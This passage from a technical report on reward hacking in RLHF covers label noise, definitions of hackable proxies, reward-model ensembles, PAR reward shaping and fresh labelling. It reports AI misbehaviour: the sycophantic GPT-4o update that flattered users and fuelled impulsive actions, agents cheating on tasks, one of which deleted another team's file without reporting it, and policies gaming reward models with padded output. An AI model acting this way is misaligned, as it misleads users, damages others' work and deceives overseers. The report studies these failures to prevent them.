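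Even random labelling mistakes can cause this. Suppose that responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and that annotators compare A with B and A with C many times. If a random 20% of the labels are reversed, an ordinary reward model learns gaps of 0.57 and 1.22 in place of 1 and 3. It still ranks all three responses correctly. But compare a policy that always writes B with one that writes C 40% of the time and A otherwise:

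| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C 40% of the time, A 60% | 1.20 | 0.49 |

The proxy scores the worse policy higher, so a reward model can rank every response correctly and still be hackable. The noise-corrected loss would restore the gaps to 1 and 3 and remove the conflict if its noise setting were exactly 0.2. A setting of 0.1 would give gaps of 0.72 and 1.65, which are still not in the ratio of 1 to 3.

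Limiting the KL divergence doesn't avoid the theorem either, because the policies within a fixed divergence of the reference model also contain an open set, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. A tight limit does reduce how much true reward can be lost. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies makes more of a difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without scoring them all the same. A reward model therefore has to meet a weaker requirement when it is used to choose among ten saved checkpoints than when a policy is trained against it.

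The theorem means that reweighting preference pairs can almost never guarantee that a reward model is safe from hacking. The weights would have to make the difference in reward between any two responses proportional to the true difference, even for responses that nobody has compared. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

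They also accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even when the proxy undervalues some excellent behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. A hackable proxy makes reward hacking possible, but the definition doesn't measure how likely or harmful that hacking is.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, the proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the reference model. It is then hackable if the policy $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ that maximises it does worse than the reference model:

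$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

By this looser standard, the proxy with mislabelled comparisons is safe, because the policy that maximises it always writes C, the best response. A weighting method could therefore meet the standard without getting every gap right. But the standard allows some over-optimisation. A proxy would pass even if optimising it first improved the policy and then reversed most of the gain, as long as the final policy was no worse than the reference model.

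### When users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The post did not estimate how much each change contributed.

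Users rated single responses, so this part of the reward had no pairs to reweight. Converting the ratings into pairs wouldn't have solved the problem, because the labels would still have reflected what users liked. The relevant weights were those on the reward signals. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal and trails it by 2 points on user ratings. The honest answer wins by 0.5 if user ratings count for a quarter as much as the primary signal, but loses by 0.5 if they count for three quarters as much.

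The tests before release had a similar weakness. The few users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. A weighting method validated with the same user approval would also have missed the sycophancy.

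In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change requires new measurements, because a thumbs-up given right after an answer cannot show whether the user was still glad of the advice a month later.

### When an agent cheats on its task

Preference models play a smaller part in training agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. Baldo and colleagues describe automated checks of the result, such as unit tests for code, as the standard source of reward for tasks where such checks are possible.

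Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the tracker, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

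In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. If a training task rewarded the amount of space freed, this deletion would earn a high reward, however carefully the developers had weighted their preference pairs. They would have to change how the task is scored so that it also protects other teams' files. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise describes careful design of training tasks as the way to stop models from learning unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

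The tracker measures what finished models do, not how they learned to do it. Differences between models could come from better checks, other parts of training or how the models interpret instructions. Cheating is also difficult to count. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model used to detect cheating may miss some cases.

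Developers could also show annotators pairs of agent runs, one honest and one that cheats, and train a reward model on their choices. Reweighting could then change how much each of these pairs affects training, but most of the benefit would come from the new comparisons themselves. Annotators would need to notice the cheating, which is hard in a run with hundreds of steps.

### Ensembles of reward models

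One alternative to reweighting is to score each response with several reward models and combine the scores, in the hope that their errors differ.

How much this helps depends on how far their errors agree. If each of $K$ models has errors with variance $v$, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $c$, the average of their scores has an error variance of

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{K}\right).$$

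With five models and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance of the models' average is 68% of a single model's variance. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 60%.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied why reward models differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. On held-out summary and dialogue pairs, the 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

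Ensembles were more robust than single reward models, and those whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best, but they did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, because all the reward models favored these outputs. An ensemble can therefore reduce chance errors, including some that appear only after the policy has changed, but it can't correct for a spurious feature or rater bias that every member learned.

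Ensembles take considerable compute, because each of the five models must score every response and the most effective ensembles also require five pretraining runs. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so a minimum or median across models is meaningless until their scores share a common zero. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

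Ensembles combine easily with weighting. Developers can train each member on weighted pairs, or use disagreement among the members to set the weights, much as *Secrets of RLHF* used ten reward models to estimate the strength of each preference. But if all the members are trained with the same weights, any mistake in those weights becomes an error that they share.

### Limiting the reward for extreme scores

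Reward shaping leaves the reward model alone and changes how its score enters reinforcement learning. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares the policy's response $y$ with a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ would win the comparison. A response that scores 2 points higher than the other response gets a reward of 0.88, a 6-point lead gets 0.998, and a 10-point lead gets almost 1. The policy's reward therefore rises quickly with its first improvements and barely changes once the score is already high.

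Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. They chose the checkpoint with the highest win rate on separate test prompts.

| Reward | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Five reward models averaged into one | 60.7% | 70.0% |
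| Rescaled by the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented the collapse but did not improve on the best policy reached during ordinary training, so it would not have helped someone who could tell when to stop. Its advantage is that exactly when training stops matters less. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass, PAR kept its win rate, while the averaged reward model and the rescaled reward did not.

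The collapse may also have had less to do with the reward model than it appears from the table. Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards made PPO's value network unstable. With GRPO, which has no value network, they saw no reward hacking even without shaping, and PAR brought only a slight gain. Shaping might therefore help less with GRPO.

PAR adds little computation, since one reference response per prompt was enough. It does not correct any of the six causes, because the logistic function preserves the order of the scores. A padded answer that outscores a better one still gets a higher reward, and the difference can be large if both scores are moderate. Weighting the preference pairs can change that order, so the two approaches complement each other. Fu and colleagues describe PAR as independent of work on reward models and data.

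Using both methods may require some retuning. The gap filter, for example, produced reward models whose scores were further apart. If weighting doubled the gaps, a response that led by 2 points would lead by 4 and earn a reward of 0.98 instead of 0.88. Further improvement would then add less reward.

### New labels on the policy's current responses

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current responses addresses distribution shift most directly. In the example with terse and overlong summaries, the importance weights were 1/9 and 9, so by the earlier formula for weighted samples, 1,000 reweighted pairs are only about as informative as 123 new ones. Reweighted pairs are far less informative still for real language models, whose probability ratios are much more extreme.

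New labels require another round of annotation each time the policy has moved far enough, and there is limited evidence that they prevent reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues added one round of new pairs, which did not stop over-optimisation, but those pairs were labelled automatically. The GPT-4o update did use human ratings, from ChatGPT users, and the model became more sycophantic. New labels correct a reward model that no longer predicts what raters prefer, but they also pass on the raters' mistakes.

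New labels combine well with importance weights. Pairs from the current policy need no correction and can count in full, while the weights determine how much each older pair contributes. This is safest when the policy has changed only a little since the last round, because the weights on the older pairs are then close to 1. Label-noise corrections can also be used with new labels, but they should not treat a new label as suspect just because it conflicts with the old reward model, since such conflicts are often the reason for collecting new labels.
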